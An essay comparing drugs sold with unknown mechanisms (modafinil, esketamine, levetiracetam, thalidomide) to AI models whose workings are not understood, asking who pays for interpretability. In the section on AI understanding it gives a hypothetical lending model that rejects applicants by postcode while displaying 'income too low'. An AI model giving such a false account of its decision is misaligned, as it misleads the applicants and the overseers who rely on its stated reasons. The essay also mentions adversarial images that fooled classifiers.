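# Do markets pay for understanding? What drugs with unknown mechanisms suggest about AI

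## What drug regulators and insurers ask for, and where mechanism comes in

Doctors in the United States prescribe modafinil, originally under the brand name Provigil, to help people stay awake when they have narcolepsy or certain other conditions that cause excessive sleepiness. Its label has a section on the drug's mechanism of action, the chain of events in the body through which a drug produces its effect. That section includes the sentence "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." The manufacturer ran the trials, won approval and built a business on the drug without knowing its mechanism.

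Companies that sell AI models are in a comparable position. They know how they trained a model and can measure how well it performs, but they usually cannot trace how it reached a particular answer. Research that would tell them costs money, and it is not at all clear that customers will pay for it when they can already see that the product works. Medicine is a good place to look for evidence because drugs with unknown mechanisms have been on sale for more than a century. For many of them, it is possible to find out who eventually paid to learn the mechanism, at what stage, and what they got for the money.

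### Mechanism, target and the two ways of finding a drug

A drug's mechanism has several levels. At the level of the molecule, aspirin disables an enzyme called cyclooxygenase by attaching a small chemical group to it. At the level of the cell, blood platelets then stop making thromboxane, a substance that makes them clump. As a result, clots form less readily in the blood vessels, and patients at high risk have fewer heart attacks. Researchers worked out the details at different times. Chemists at Bayer made the drug in 1897, the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins (substances involved in pain and swelling), and crystallographers published the structure of the disabled enzyme in 1995. Whether a mechanism is "known" is therefore a matter of degree, since pharmacologists may understand a drug thoroughly at one level and hardly at all at the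 next.

An account of how a drug works usually starts with its target, the molecule, most often a protein, that the drug binds to in order to produce its effect. *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu and colleagues, 2016) counts a protein as a target only if there is evidence that binding it is responsible for the drug's benefit. Antipsychotic drugs bind tightly to many receptors in the brain, but the map lists only two as targets, one for dopamine and one for serotonin, because nobody has shown that the others contribute to the therapeutic effect. Binding to something other than the intended target can still affect the patient. Pharmacologists call the result an off-target effect, and it is often a side effect.

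Some drugs have a known mechanism but no target. The essay *Not every drug has its target* collects examples such as calcium carbonate, an antacid that neutralises acid in the gut, and polyethylene glycol, a laxative that works by holding water there. The mechanism of general anaesthetics, however, is still disputed after well over a century of study. Researchers disagree about whether these drugs bind directly to receptors on nerve cells or act on them indirectly, by disturbing the fatty membrane around the cell. The counts given later depend on whether researchers were counting drugs with no known target or drugs with no known mechanism.

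Whether a company knows the target at the time of sale depends partly on how it found the drug. In phenotypic screening, researchers test which compounds change a cell, tissue or animal in the desired way, without first choosing a target. The hepatitis C drug daclatasvir began this way. Scientists at Bristol-Myers Squibb looked for compounds that stopped the virus from copying itself inside cells, and worked out which viral protein their compound hit by studying mutant viruses that had become resistant to it. *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development* points out that finding the target after a phenotypic screen takes additional effort. This is a separate expense that a company can put off.

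In target-based discovery, researchers instead choose a target first and then look for compounds that act on it. The standard example is imatinib. Biologists had established that one abnormal enzyme drives chronic myeloid leukaemia, and chemists then designed a molecule to block it. Companies choose targets on various grounds, including genetic support, which is evidence from human genetics that the gene for a drug's target influences the disease. According to *AI approaches for the discovery and validation of drug targets*, most drugs to date came from the phenotype-first route. Large companies tried to improve their odds by testing ever more compounds, and by the mid-2000s most of them held libraries of one to two million. The cost of this pushed the industry towards choosing targets first, and developers began to spend money on biological understanding at the start of a project in the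 hope of wasting less later.

### What a company must prove

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* describes the process. After laboratory and animal studies, the company tests the drug in people in three phases. Phase I uses a small number of volunteers to establish dosing and find acute side effects. Phases II and III use larger groups of patients to gather evidence that the drug helps and to keep checking for harm. The company then applies for approval, and FDA staff consider whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, whether the label is appropriate, and whether the factory can make the drug reliably.

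The legal standard for effectiveness, which Congress added in 1962, is "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations. These are generally trials that compare patients on the drug with similar patients on a placebo or another treatment. The FDA has traditionally read the standard as requiring at least two Phase III trials, each convincing on its own, but it has some flexibility and can accept less trial evidence when mechanistic data support it. An application must also report the drug's pharmacodynamics (what it does to the body) and pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and removes it). A company can measure all of this without knowing why its drug lifts depression or prevents seizures.

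Outcome trials measure what happens to patients, such as heart attacks or deaths. Other trials rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood level or a scan that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. Mechanism matters indirectly in these trials, because trusting a surrogate means believing something about how the disease works. Neither kind of trial requires the company to explain how the drug itself works.

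*Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* states that a company does not need to know a drug's mechanism to get FDA approval if the drug shows safety and some efficacy. It gives the example of metformin, a mainstay of diabetes treatment whose mechanism remains unclear. The review adds that a company may be able to shorten or skip Phase II trials when it understands the mechanism well. If so, that understanding can save a developer time and money even when the regulator does not require it.

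### The duty to disclose ignorance

US drug law deals with mechanism most directly in its labelling rules, which differ by the age of the drug. For older products, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling* requires the maker to summarise the drug's actions in humans. If the mode of action is unknown, the label "shall contain a statement about the lack of information". For products with an application or a new use that the FDA has approved since the end of June 2001, the Code's *Requirements on content and format of labeling* sets a fixed order of headings, in which item 12.1 is "Mechanism of action". The detailed rule for that item requires the label to summarise what is known at levels from the receptor to the whole body, or to state that the mechanism is not known.

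Neither rule sends the maker back to the laboratory. One sentence admitting ignorance satisfies the law, and the sentence costs nothing.

Other parts of the older rule also favor what doctors can observe over what theory predicts. A company generally needs a waiver to cite test-tube or animal data on its label unless clinical trials have shown that the data matter to patients, so it can't use a persuasive mechanism alone to widen its claims for a drug. Similarly, the maker must add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence linking the drug to a serious hazard, and "a causal relationship need not have been proved". Under contraindications, the situations in which doctors should not use the drug, the maker must list known hazards and leave out theoretical ones. One exception is that when two drugs interact, the label must briefly describe how. Prescribers can apply that knowledge to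 other patients' combinations of pills.

After a regulator approves a drug, insurers and public health systems decide whether to pay for it by asking what it adds to the treatments they already cover. In the United States, committees of doctors and pharmacists typically review the trial results for an insurer, which then negotiates the price and may restrict who gets the drug. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence estimates how much length and quality of life a drug adds and compares that with its cost. This calculation doesn't include how well anyone understands how the drug works. But a company may cite the drug's mechanism to argue that a benefit seen over a two-year trial will last for twenty years.

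### How many drugs have no known mechanism

The most familiar figures come from *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané et al., 2012), which reported that 7% of approved drugs supposedly had no known primary target and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. In a less well-known part of the study, the researchers compared the chemical structures of the drugs without targets with those of compounds whose targets were on record, because similar molecules tend to bind similar proteins. This gave them a predicted target for many of the drugs. When they checked the literature, they found that in most cases the target had already been published but the common databases had missed it. Only 13 FDA-approved drugs were left without a known target.

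So a good part of the apparent ignorance was poor record-keeping. The search shortened the list of drugs without a *target*, but it reduced the 18% much less, since knowing which protein a drug binds may not explain how that binding affects the cell and then the patient.

Santos and colleagues used a different method and arrived at a higher figure than 13. Three teams of curators reviewed 1,669 drugs, nearly all FDA-approved, reading the label first and turning to the scientific literature when the label didn't help. If the literature offered nothing conclusive, they assigned no target. They assigned targets to 1,578 drugs, leaving 91, or about 5%, without one.

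Santos and colleagues' account of dronedarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that the FDA approved in 2009, shows why such counts never quite agree. The label lists the mechanism as unknown, but one published survey listed three targets and one database listed a single potassium channel. Another database listed 18 proteins, all marked as having an uncertain role, and a fourth source named no primary target. None of the four included the channel that a more recent study identified as the likely reason the drug slows the heart. Santos and colleagues call their annotations a snapshot of current knowledge, which seems right. A single percentage for "drugs we do not understand" would look more precise than it is.

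In a newer count, *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) classified every new drug that the FDA and its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), approved between 2013 and 2023. They listed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of 583 FDA approvals (about 8%) and 12 of 424 EMA approvals (about 3%), even though choosing the target first was already established practice in that period.

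Of the 49 drugs with unclear mechanisms, 32 are among the 185 that only the FDA approved. Among the FDA's other 398 approvals, the share is about 4%, close to the European figure. Lau and Seifert read the transatlantic difference as a sign that the FDA accepts more uncertainty, but companies may never have applied to the EMA for some of the 185, and the study leaves out drugs that reached European patients through national procedures. The study also treats "antibodies", "vaccines" and "gene-/cell therapy" as mechanisms, though they are kinds of product, so it would not count an antibody that nobody fully understands as unclear. The true share of unclear drugs could well be higher than 8%.

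### Two drugs that sell anyway

Modafinil reached the US market at the end of the 1990s. By about 2010, shortly before cheap generic copies arrived, the brand-name version, Provigil, brought in roughly a billion dollars a year for its maker, Cephalon. The drug's mechanism is listed as unknown on the label, but laboratory work has shown that modafinil binds to the protein that clears dopamine from the gaps between nerve cells. This may well be part of how the drug works, but Cephalon did not have to establish that to sell it.

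Esketamine is a more recent example. Johnson & Johnson has sold it in the United States since March 2019 as Spravato, a nasal spray for depression. It is one of the two mirror-image forms of ketamine, an anaesthetic that the FDA first approved in 1970. Pharmacologists know that it blocks the NMDA receptor, a protein through which nerve cells respond to the chemical messenger glutamate. But the current US label, Janssen's *SPRAVATO (esketamine) nasal spray* (2026), includes the sentence "The mechanism by which esketamine exerts its antidepressant effect is unknown."

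Spravato has sold well despite its unknown mechanism. Johnson & Johnson reported worldwide sales of $1,696 million for 2025, up 57% from $1,077 million in 2024. The United States accounted for $1,485 million of the 2025 total. Buyers also accepted considerable inconvenience. Because the spray can cause sedation, a feeling of detachment and slowed breathing, patients must stay under observation for at least two hours after each dose, and the drug is available only through a restricted programme. These restrictions address effects that doctors have seen, and they work whether or not anyone can explain those effects.

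Spravato's label in the Philippines says more about how the drug works. The text on file with the Philippine FDA proposes that blocking the NMDA receptor causes a brief rise in glutamate, which stimulates a second type of receptor, which in turn increases growth signals that restore connections between nerve cells in brain regions involved in mood. It attributes this account to evidence in the literature. The drug and the underlying science are the same, but the labels differ in how much conjecture they include under the heading of mechanism.

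These sales figures show that a drug can earn more than a billion dollars a year without a known mechanism. They don't show that buyers place no value on understanding, because nobody offered them an equally effective, fully explained version of esketamine at a higher price. For someone with depression that other drugs have failed to relieve, the alternative to an unexplained treatment may be no effective treatment. Evidence about willingness to pay for understanding has to come from cases where buyers could choose whether to buy it separately.

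### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, calls this situation "intellectual debt", which people take on when they use answers that work before anyone knows why. Doing so can be sensible. Zittrain concedes that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown, and some mechanisms are discovered later, as aspirin's was. He argues that machine learning has brought the trial-and-error pattern of drug discovery to many other fields at once, and that unexplained answers are accumulating faster than people are explaining them.

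One of Zittrain's three reasons to worry is that without a theory of why something works, it is hard to predict when it will stop working. His examples come from image recognition. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat in a way people could not see, and Google's classifier labeled it with certainty as guacamole. They also made a plastic turtle that the software classified as a rifle from every angle. In the same way, researchers have fooled systems that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, and Zittrain notes that insurance payments could give someone a motive to do so. High average accuracy does not rule out such failures, because it was measured on other cases.

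Systems that behave well alone may behave badly together. In 2011 a biologist found an ordinary second-hand book about flies listed on Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller was automatically setting its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival set its own at 1.27059 times the first seller's. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27% every round. Drug combinations pose the same problem. Among 100 drugs there are 4,950 possible pairs, not counting combinations of three or more, and no company can run a trial on each. Zittrain observes that many bad interactions are discovered only after the drugs are on the market.

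The last worry, and the one most directly related to payment, is about who does the research. Private companies hold much of the data and computing power behind machine learning, and they may be content with answers that lack theory. Academics are the natural people to supply the theory, but they may never see the systems that need it. If public funding also moves towards projects that promise answers, even universities will have less reason to look for explanations. Zittrain proposes a sort of public balance sheet that would record where society relies on unexplained answers. He also proposes depositing widely used data sets and algorithms where academics can study them.

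The argument is stronger on some points than on others. Drug regulators already handle much intellectual debt by observation alone. They require trials, collect reports of side effects and issue warnings without waiting for proof of cause. Someone could argue that more testing of AI systems would likewise address the worries about rare failures and interactions, without any theory. But testing finds a failure only where somebody thought to look or has already been harmed, and a theory can help predict failures in advance. The history of particular drugs can help settle how often theory does this and whether the warning is worth its cost. The worry about research funding does not depend on how useful those warnings are, because it is a prediction about incentives, that people who profit from an answer will not pay to explain it without outside pressure.

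### What understanding means for AI, and who might buy it

Vendors and customers of AI models often confuse behavioural testing, interpretability and explanations. Behavioural testing means judging a model by its outputs on chosen inputs, without looking inside it. Benchmarks are behavioural tests, and a clinical trial tests a drug in much the same way. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, and is the counterpart of research into a drug's mechanism. The explanations that matter to customers are the reasons users receive for an AI output, which may not match what the model computed. For example, a lending model might reject an applicant because of their postcode but display "income too low". A bank that pays for such explanations has not necessarily paid for any understanding of its model. The Philippine account of esketamine raises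 a similar problem, because it is plausible but a reader of the label cannot check whether it is true.

Four groups could pay for understanding, of drugs or of AI models.

The ordinary customers for drugs are patients, doctors and insurers, and those for AI are individual users and business buyers. They would show a demand for understanding by choosing a product because someone can explain how it works, or by accepting a higher price, a delay or somewhat worse performance for such a product. In medicine, the doctor chooses the drug, the patient takes it and the insurer pays most of the bill.

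Regulators seldom pay for knowledge themselves, but they can make it a condition of sale. The company then pays for it and passes on as much of the cost as it can to its customers. Company fees also fund most of the reviewing. According to Lau and Seifert, they made up 69.2% of the FDA's budget for human drugs in 2024. As the labelling rules show, US regulators have mostly accepted disclosure about a drug's mechanism rather than requiring companies to establish it.

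Developers may pay for understanding because it helps them make the product. It can help them avoid a bad target, shorten a trial or find a better successor to an existing drug. Customers then pay for it through the price of a product they would have bought anyway, much as they pay for the factory.

Governments and charities pay for knowledge that no single company could keep to itself. The Congressional Research Service notes that drug development often begins with basic research that the federal government has conducted or funded. A company that builds on this research gets part of its understanding for free, and so do its competitors.

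These groups overlap, because a developer's research budget comes largely from past sales or from investors who hope for future ones. In that sense, customers fund nearly everything a profitable company does. It is more useful to ask who decided the knowledge was worth having, and whether anyone would have obtained it if the decision had been left to the buyer.

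## Levetiracetam: an epilepsy drug whose target was found after it was sold

Levetiracetam is an epilepsy drug that the Belgian company UCB sells as Keppra. When the FDA approved it in November 1999, nobody knew which molecule it bound to. Scientists at UCB identified this target in 2004, and the company then tested new drugs that bind to it more tightly. One of these, brivaracetam, has been on sale as Briviact since 2016. Few companies have sold one drug without knowing its target and then used the target to choose a closely related drug to sell, so the two drugs are a rough natural experiment on how much the knowledge was worth and to whom.

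### A failed memory drug

UCB discovered levetiracetam in 1977 while looking for a successor to piracetam, its drug for memory problems. Levetiracetam did little for patients with cognitive impairment, but it suppressed seizures in a strain of mice that convulse when they hear loud noise.

The usual laboratory tests would have ruled out levetiracetam. Many research programmes, including the US government's, first tested candidate drugs on normal rodents, triggering seizures with a strong electric shock or a chemical called pentylenetetrazole. Levetiracetam failed both tests, even at 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. In 1989 UCB commissioned the pharmacologist Wolfgang Löscher to try it on "kindled" rats, which develop lasting epilepsy after repeated mild stimulation of the brain. A dose of 54 milligrams per kilogram raised the threshold for starting a seizure in these rats by 150%.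 Löscher predicted that the drug would work against partial seizures, which begin in one part of the brain, and clinical trials later confirmed this. Researchers could discover the drug's effect without knowing its target, but they needed a better animal model.

The lack of a known target did not deter public insurers either. In June 2001 the Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC), which advises the Australian government on drug subsidies, backed levetiracetam for partial seizures that other drugs had not controlled, according to PBAC's *Public Summary Document* (2008). The committee backed it on a "cost-minimisation" basis, which generally means that the government pays no more than it would for an existing drug that works about as well.

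### The search for the binding site

UCB started looking for the target well before it had a product to sell. By 1993 its scientists had radioactively labeled levetiracetam and found that it bound to a specific site in brain tissue that other epilepsy drugs did not bind to. The site was probably on a protein. *Antiepileptic Drug Discovery and Development* reports that levetiracetam was 150 times as potent as its mirror image in the noise-sensitive mice, and such sensitivity to shape is typical of drugs that fit into a protein. According to the review, UCB was looking for the target in order to find better compounds.

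In *The synaptic vesicle protein SV2A is the binding site* (2004), Lynch, Lambeng and colleagues identified the protein that levetiracetam binds to. The binding site was concentrated in synaptic vesicles, the tiny sacs in which nerve endings store chemical messengers before releasing them. The researchers used a version of the drug that bonds permanently to its binding site under light, and it tagged a protein of about the right size to be SV2A, a known part of the vesicle wall. The drug did not bind to brain tissue from mice that lacked SV2A. When the researchers made fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, produce SV2A, levetiracetam and related compounds bound to those cells. SV2A was therefore both necessary and sufficient for binding. Two closely related proteins, SV2B and SV2C, did not bind the drug.

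The team also compared a series of related compounds, because a drug can bind to a protein without working through it. The more tightly a compound bound to SV2A, the better it protected mice from noise-induced seizures. UCB researchers later found the same pattern in two other rodent models. They also bred mice with half the normal amount of SV2A. Levetiracetam protected these mice less well than normal ones, while valproate, an epilepsy drug that does not act through SV2A, worked equally well in both. It is therefore unlikely that the altered mice were simply harder to treat.

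UCB's scientists did much of this work, with some support from the US Public Health Service, and the company expected a return on it. In its announcement, UCB (2004) said it had filed two patent applications and described SV2A as a platform for discovering new drugs. It also used the finding to market Keppra. Chief executive Roch Doliveux said the finding helped explain why Keppra was making such a difference to patients, and that the drug could become the first blockbuster in epilepsy.

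### What SV2A does not explain

More than twenty years later, researchers still do not know how binding to SV2A prevents a seizure. *Control of Synaptotagmin‐1 Trafficking by SV2A*, a 2025 review, describes levetiracetam as the most widely used anti-seizure medication and its mechanism as unknown.

One candidate explanation in the review is that levetiracetam might disrupt the interaction between SV2A and synaptotagmin-1, a protein that helps trigger the release of chemical messengers. In brain tissue from normal mice, the drug makes rapidly firing synapses weaken sooner, which would fit with nerve endings taking longer to recycle their used vesicles. But disrupting the interaction should leave more synaptotagmin-1 on the cell surface, which researchers think speeds up recycling, so the hypothesis seems to predict the opposite of what they observe.

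It is unclear whether levetiracetam activates SV2A or blocks it, as *Puzzling Out Synaptic Vesicle 2 Family Members Functions* pointed out in 2017. Mice without the protein have seizures and die within three weeks, so a drug that simply blocked it should make epilepsy worse. But nerve cells with too much SV2A malfunction in much the same way as cells with none, and levetiracetam corrects the effects of the excess. UCB has also found compounds that bind tightly to SV2A but don't stop seizures and even counteract levetiracetam. A compound's effect on seizures therefore evidently depends on what it does to the protein after binding, as well as on how tightly it binds.

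More recent work has produced detailed images of the binding. Liu, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Recognition of antiepileptic brivaracetam by synaptic vesicle protein 2A*, used electron microscopy of frozen samples to study how the protein binds brivaracetam. Drug Target Review's *Researchers identify new drug site on epilepsy target SV2A* reports that a team led by St. Jude Children's Research Hospital and UT Southwestern has mapped how levetiracetam binds and found a second site where experimental compounds attach. Chemists may be able to use that site to make more potent drugs. The images do not show what happens in the nerve cell after a drug binds.

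The same gap exists for other drugs. Vincent, Nueda and colleagues (2022) warn in *Phenotypic Drug Discovery* that knowing a drug's target may even lead a company to make bad decisions. Knowing daclatasvir's target, a viral protein, did not explain how the drug could work with less than one molecule for every thousand copies of that protein.

### Brivaracetam and the value of a binding test

UCB could start designing successors without knowing the whole mechanism. It could quickly test whether a compound bound to the site, and binding predicted whether the compound would protect an animal. The company tested about 12,000 compounds for binding in the laboratory, which eliminated nine-tenths of them before any animal testing. It then tried the remaining 1,200 in the noise-sensitive mice and studied about 30 in detail.

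This programme produced brivaracetam, which binds SV2A 15 to 30 times as tightly as levetiracetam does. The difference in potency was far larger in one mouse model of drug-resistant seizures. The dose that protected half the animals was 4.4 milligrams per kilogram for brivaracetam and 1,089 for levetiracetam.

The timing complicates the natural experiment. When UCB announced the discovery of SV2A in June 2004, it already had two drug candidates in clinical development that interacted better with the protein than Keppra did. Its chemists had been working from the binding site found in 1993, before anyone knew which protein it belonged to. Brivaracetam is also just levetiracetam with a propyl group added, so UCB might have found it by making variants and testing them in mice, much as it had found levetiracetam. The binding test made the search faster, but nobody knows by how much.

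UCB studied brivaracetam in about 3,000 patients over roughly nine years. In the largest of the main trials, about 39% of patients who added 100 milligrams a day to their existing drugs had their seizures cut by at least half, compared with 22% of those who added a placebo. US and European regulators approved it in 2016 as an add-on treatment for partial seizures in patients aged 16 and over.

Because brivaracetam binds more tightly, its dose is 50 to 200 milligrams a day, compared with the usual 1,000 to 3,000 for levetiracetam. A more potent drug does not necessarily stop more seizures, however. Indirect comparisons suggest that the two drugs work about equally well, though the trials enrolled different kinds of patients. Brivaracetam also failed in two late-stage trials against the muscle jerks of Unverricht–Lundborg disease, a rare inherited epilepsy, after small studies had suggested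 that levetiracetam might help.

Brivaracetam may have an advantage in side effects, the most serious of which are behavioural with levetiracetam. Because brivaracetam acts more selectively on SV2A, UCB ran a small study that switched patients with these problems to it, and they benefited. The evidence is weak because everyone in the study knew which drug they were taking, but it would matter to a doctor whose patient had become irritable or aggressive on levetiracetam.

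### Padsevonil

UCB then developed padsevonil, which binds to SV2A about 2,000 times as tightly as levetiracetam and 100 times as tightly as brivaracetam, and also binds to SV2B and SV2C. UCB designed it to act on a second target as well, the GABA-A receptor, through which nerve cells reduce one another's activity. *Single-Target Versus Multi-Target Drugs Versus Combinations of Drugs With Multiple Targets* explains that UCB wanted both actions in one molecule because, in animals, levetiracetam and drugs that strengthen GABA's effect had prevented seizures better together than expected from their separate effects.

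The animal results were strong and a small early trial looked promising, so UCB started two large trials that partly overlapped. Rademacher, Toledo and colleagues (2022) reported in *Efficacy and safety of adjunctive padsevonil in adults with drug‐resistant focal epilepsy* that both failed. In the first, 410 patients took one of four doses or a placebo on top of their usual drugs. Over twelve weeks, seizures fell by 12% to 19% more on padsevonil than on placebo, but the differences were not statistically significant and higher doses did no better than lower ones. The second trial had treated 231 patients when UCB ended it early. Its results ranged from about 6% worse than placebo to about 6% better.

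These patients were very hard to treat. Just over half in the first trial had already tried eight or more epilepsy drugs, and a similar share were taking levetiracetam or brivaracetam when they joined, which may have limited how much effect padsevonil could add at SV2A. Patients taking neither drug responded somewhat better, but the benefit was still modest. Blood levels were as expected, so too little drug in the body does not explain the failure either. UCB stopped development because padsevonil seemed unlikely to help patients more than drugs already available.

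The relationship between binding and protection had held across a series of similar compounds in rodents. UCB extended it to a differently designed molecule and to people whose epilepsy had resisted almost every treatment, where it was little guide. Knowing the target had helped UCB make a drug that bound more tightly, but only the trials could show whether patients would benefit. Rademacher and colleagues note that no epilepsy drug has yet proved more effective than another in adequate, well-controlled trials.

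### Keppra and Briviact sales

The sales figures are easier to compare side by side. Keppra's early figures come from the 2004 announcement, UCB's *Full Year 2007 Financial Results* (2008) and its results for the following year (UCB, 2009). Briviact's annual sales come from UCB (2026), and Keppra's 2025 sales from *UCB SA FY25 EBITDA jumps on Bimzelx surge; margin hit by one-offs*. The latest figures for both drugs are in UCB's *2026 Half-Year Financial Report* (2026).

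| Period | Keppra, € million | Briviact, € million | Market conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 314 | not yet on sale | Keppra's target not yet published |
| 2007 | over 1,000 | not yet on sale | Target known for three years |
| 2008 | 1,266 | not yet on sale | US generic Keppra from November |
| 2024 | about 585 | 686 | Briviact protected from US generics |
| 2025 | 439 | 758 | Briviact's last full year of US protection |
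| January to June 2026 | 216 | 327 | US Briviact exclusivity ended in February |

Keppra's sales were already growing fast before its target was known. They rose 36% in 2003, and US prescriptions were up 58% in the year to March 2004. From 2003 to 2008 sales grew by an average of about 32% a year, so there is no sign that publishing the target made them rise faster. Publication might have helped sustain the growth, but UCB was also seeking approval to sell Keppra for children and for use without other epilepsy drugs, and either approval could have raised sales.

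Nine years after its first approval, Keppra had sales of €1,266 million. Briviact had €758 million at the same point, about 40% less even before adjusting for inflation. Keppra had offered doctors something new, whereas Briviact had to compete with cheap generic levetiracetam from the day it went on sale, so the gap does not mean that understanding made Briviact less attractive.

Given that competition, Briviact's €758 million looks like a sizeable premium over a similar drug. SV2A had been in the scientific literature for twelve years when Briviact reached the market, and generic levetiracetam had the same known target. Any premium for Briviact must therefore come from something other than knowledge of its target, such as better tolerability, faster entry into the brain, marketing, or the hope that it would help a patient for whom levetiracetam had failed. We can't tell from the sales totals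 how much each of these contributed.

Briviact's sales in the first half of 2026 give a better view of what exclusivity was worth. UCB (2026) reported that US sales fell 28%, from €296 million to €212 million, after generic versions became possible in February. At constant exchange rates, the fall was 23%. Sales rose 21% in Europe, where the drug and the science behind it were the same but UCB expected to keep exclusivity until August.

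UCB gained more from the research than these comparisons might suggest. Sales of Keppra fell by a quarter in 2025, but by then the company's newer epilepsy drug, brivaracetam, was earning more. If the discovery of the binding site led UCB to brivaracetam, it paid off by giving the company a new molecule with a new period of exclusivity. The return can't be calculated from sales alone, because they leave out the costs of the search, padsevonil's two large trials, and seletracetam, another tight-binding successor that never reached the market.

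## Thalidomide and lenalidomide: how the mechanism was found half a century later

Companies sold thalidomide and its successor lenalidomide for years without knowing what either drug bound to. UCB had looked for the target of its own drug, but it was a university laboratory in Japan that found the target of these drugs in 2010. By then thalidomide had injured thousands of children, and lenalidomide was earning more than a billion dollars a year as a cancer drug. The same protein turned out to be involved in both the injuries and the drugs' effect on cancer.

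### The disaster and the 1962 law

The German company Grünenthal made thalidomide while trying to develop an antibiotic. The drug had no effect on bacteria, so the company looked for another use and found that it put about 60% of patients to sleep (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018, *Unlocking a dark past*). Mice and rats did not get sleepy, but they tolerated very high doses, and Grünenthal concluded that the drug was completely safe. It launched thalidomide in October 1957 as Contergan, an over-the-counter sleeping pill, and said that even pregnant women could take it for morning sickness.

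A single dose of thalidomide in the first three months of pregnancy could leave a child with shortened or missing limbs. Many of the children also had damaged ears, eyes or hearts, and adults who took the drug repeatedly could suffer nerve damage. Reports of birth defects appeared soon after the launch, but the drug stayed on sale until 1961, when two independent reports confirmed that it was the cause. Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape count nearly 10,000 children harmed, about half of whom survived childhood. *The Thalidomide-Binding Domain of Cereblon Defines the CULT Domain Family* gives over 10,000, from more than 46 countries.

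The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the American applicant for better safety data and never approved the drug. Since 1938 the law had required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which Congress passed in 1962, strengthened the safety provisions and also made companies prove that their drugs worked. An application could no longer take effect just because the FDA had not objected in time.

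Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness was an odd response to it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry's prices and doubtful claims since 1959, and the scandal gave his stalled bill the votes it needed. Congress required controlled trials and closer supervision, but didn't require companies to explain how their drugs worked.

### What could have prevented the harm

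In 1957, Grünenthal could not have found out how thalidomide works, however much it spent. The drug acts through the system that cells use to dispose of unwanted proteins, and biologists did not work out the basics of that system until around 1980.

Better testing was possible without a theory of how the drug worked. In 1962 George Somers, a pharmacologist at the company that had sold thalidomide in Britain, gave it to pregnant rabbits and produced limb defects much like those in children. Faster action on the early reports would also have spared many children, whatever the animal tests had shown.

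A company has to know which animal to test. Donovan, An and colleagues write in *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4* (2018) that the lack of limb defects in rodents' offspring contributed to the drug's approval in Europe. Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape mention only that rodents survived high doses. Either way, even a careful company would have been reassured if it had tested only pregnant rats. Regulators later asked for tests in two species, usually a rodent and a rabbit, which improves the odds of detecting birth defects but doesn't explain why species differ.

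Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape see the case as an example of why researchers should understand how a drug and its target interact before a company sells it. That is reasonable advice for anyone developing a related drug today, because researchers now know why mice are a poor guide. But nobody in the 1950s could have had that understanding. Thalidomide is therefore weaker evidence for paying to understand mechanisms than its reputation suggests, though it is fairly good evidence for testing more widely and acting on what doctors report.

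### From leprosy to Revlimid

Thalidomide returned to medicine in 1964, when Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave it as a sedative to patients with a painful inflammatory complication of leprosy and saw their skin lesions clear up. The FDA approved it for this complication in 1998, under a restricted programme that required contraception and pregnancy tests. Such a programme works only where it is enforced, and babies with thalidomide injuries have continued to be born in developing countries that use the drug for leprosy.

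In 1994 researchers in Boston reported that thalidomide stops new blood vessels from growing. Tumours need blood vessels, which suggested that the drug might treat cancer. Doctors at the University of Arkansas therefore tried it in 84 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of antibody-producing cells in the bone marrow, and reported in 1999 that about a third had responded. Later work pointed to a different main explanation for the benefit.

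Meanwhile the American company Celgene was looking for a better version of the molecule. Thalidomide was known to reduce TNF-alpha, a protein that promotes inflammation, so Celgene's chemists made variants and selected those that reduced it more strongly. One was lenalidomide, sold as Revlimid. In December 2005 the FDA approved it for myelodysplastic syndrome, a disorder of blood-cell production, in patients whose bone marrow cells lack part of chromosome 5. Approval for myeloma followed in 2006.

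Revlimid brought in about $1.7 billion in 2009, before anyone knew its target. Sales passed $12 billion in 2020, according to Vincent and colleagues, and peaked at about $12.8 billion the following year. Most of the revenue came after researchers had found the target, but that doesn't show that the discovery increased sales. Celgene had also won approval for more uses, patients were staying on treatment longer, and the company had raised the price many times.

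### Cereblon

Hiroshi Handa's group at the Tokyo Institute of Technology found thalidomide's target by attaching the drug to tiny beads, mixing the beads with the contents of human cells, and washing away everything that did not stick. A protein called cereblon remained. Geneticists already knew of it because mutations in its gene can cause mild intellectual disability, but nobody had connected it with thalidomide.

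To test whether this binding mattered, the group made an altered cereblon that could not bind thalidomide and put it into zebrafish embryos. The drug normally keeps their fins from developing properly, but *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy* reports that zebrafish and chick embryos with the altered protein were unaffected. Thalidomide evidently had to bind cereblon to do its damage, at least in those animals.

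It was harder to work out what happened after thalidomide bound to cereblon. Cereblon belongs to a group of proteins that attach a small tag, ubiquitin, to other proteins. The cell then breaks down the tagged proteins. The natural guess was that thalidomide blocked this process and let unwanted proteins build up. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a 2015 review, still gave that as the presumed cause of the birth defects.

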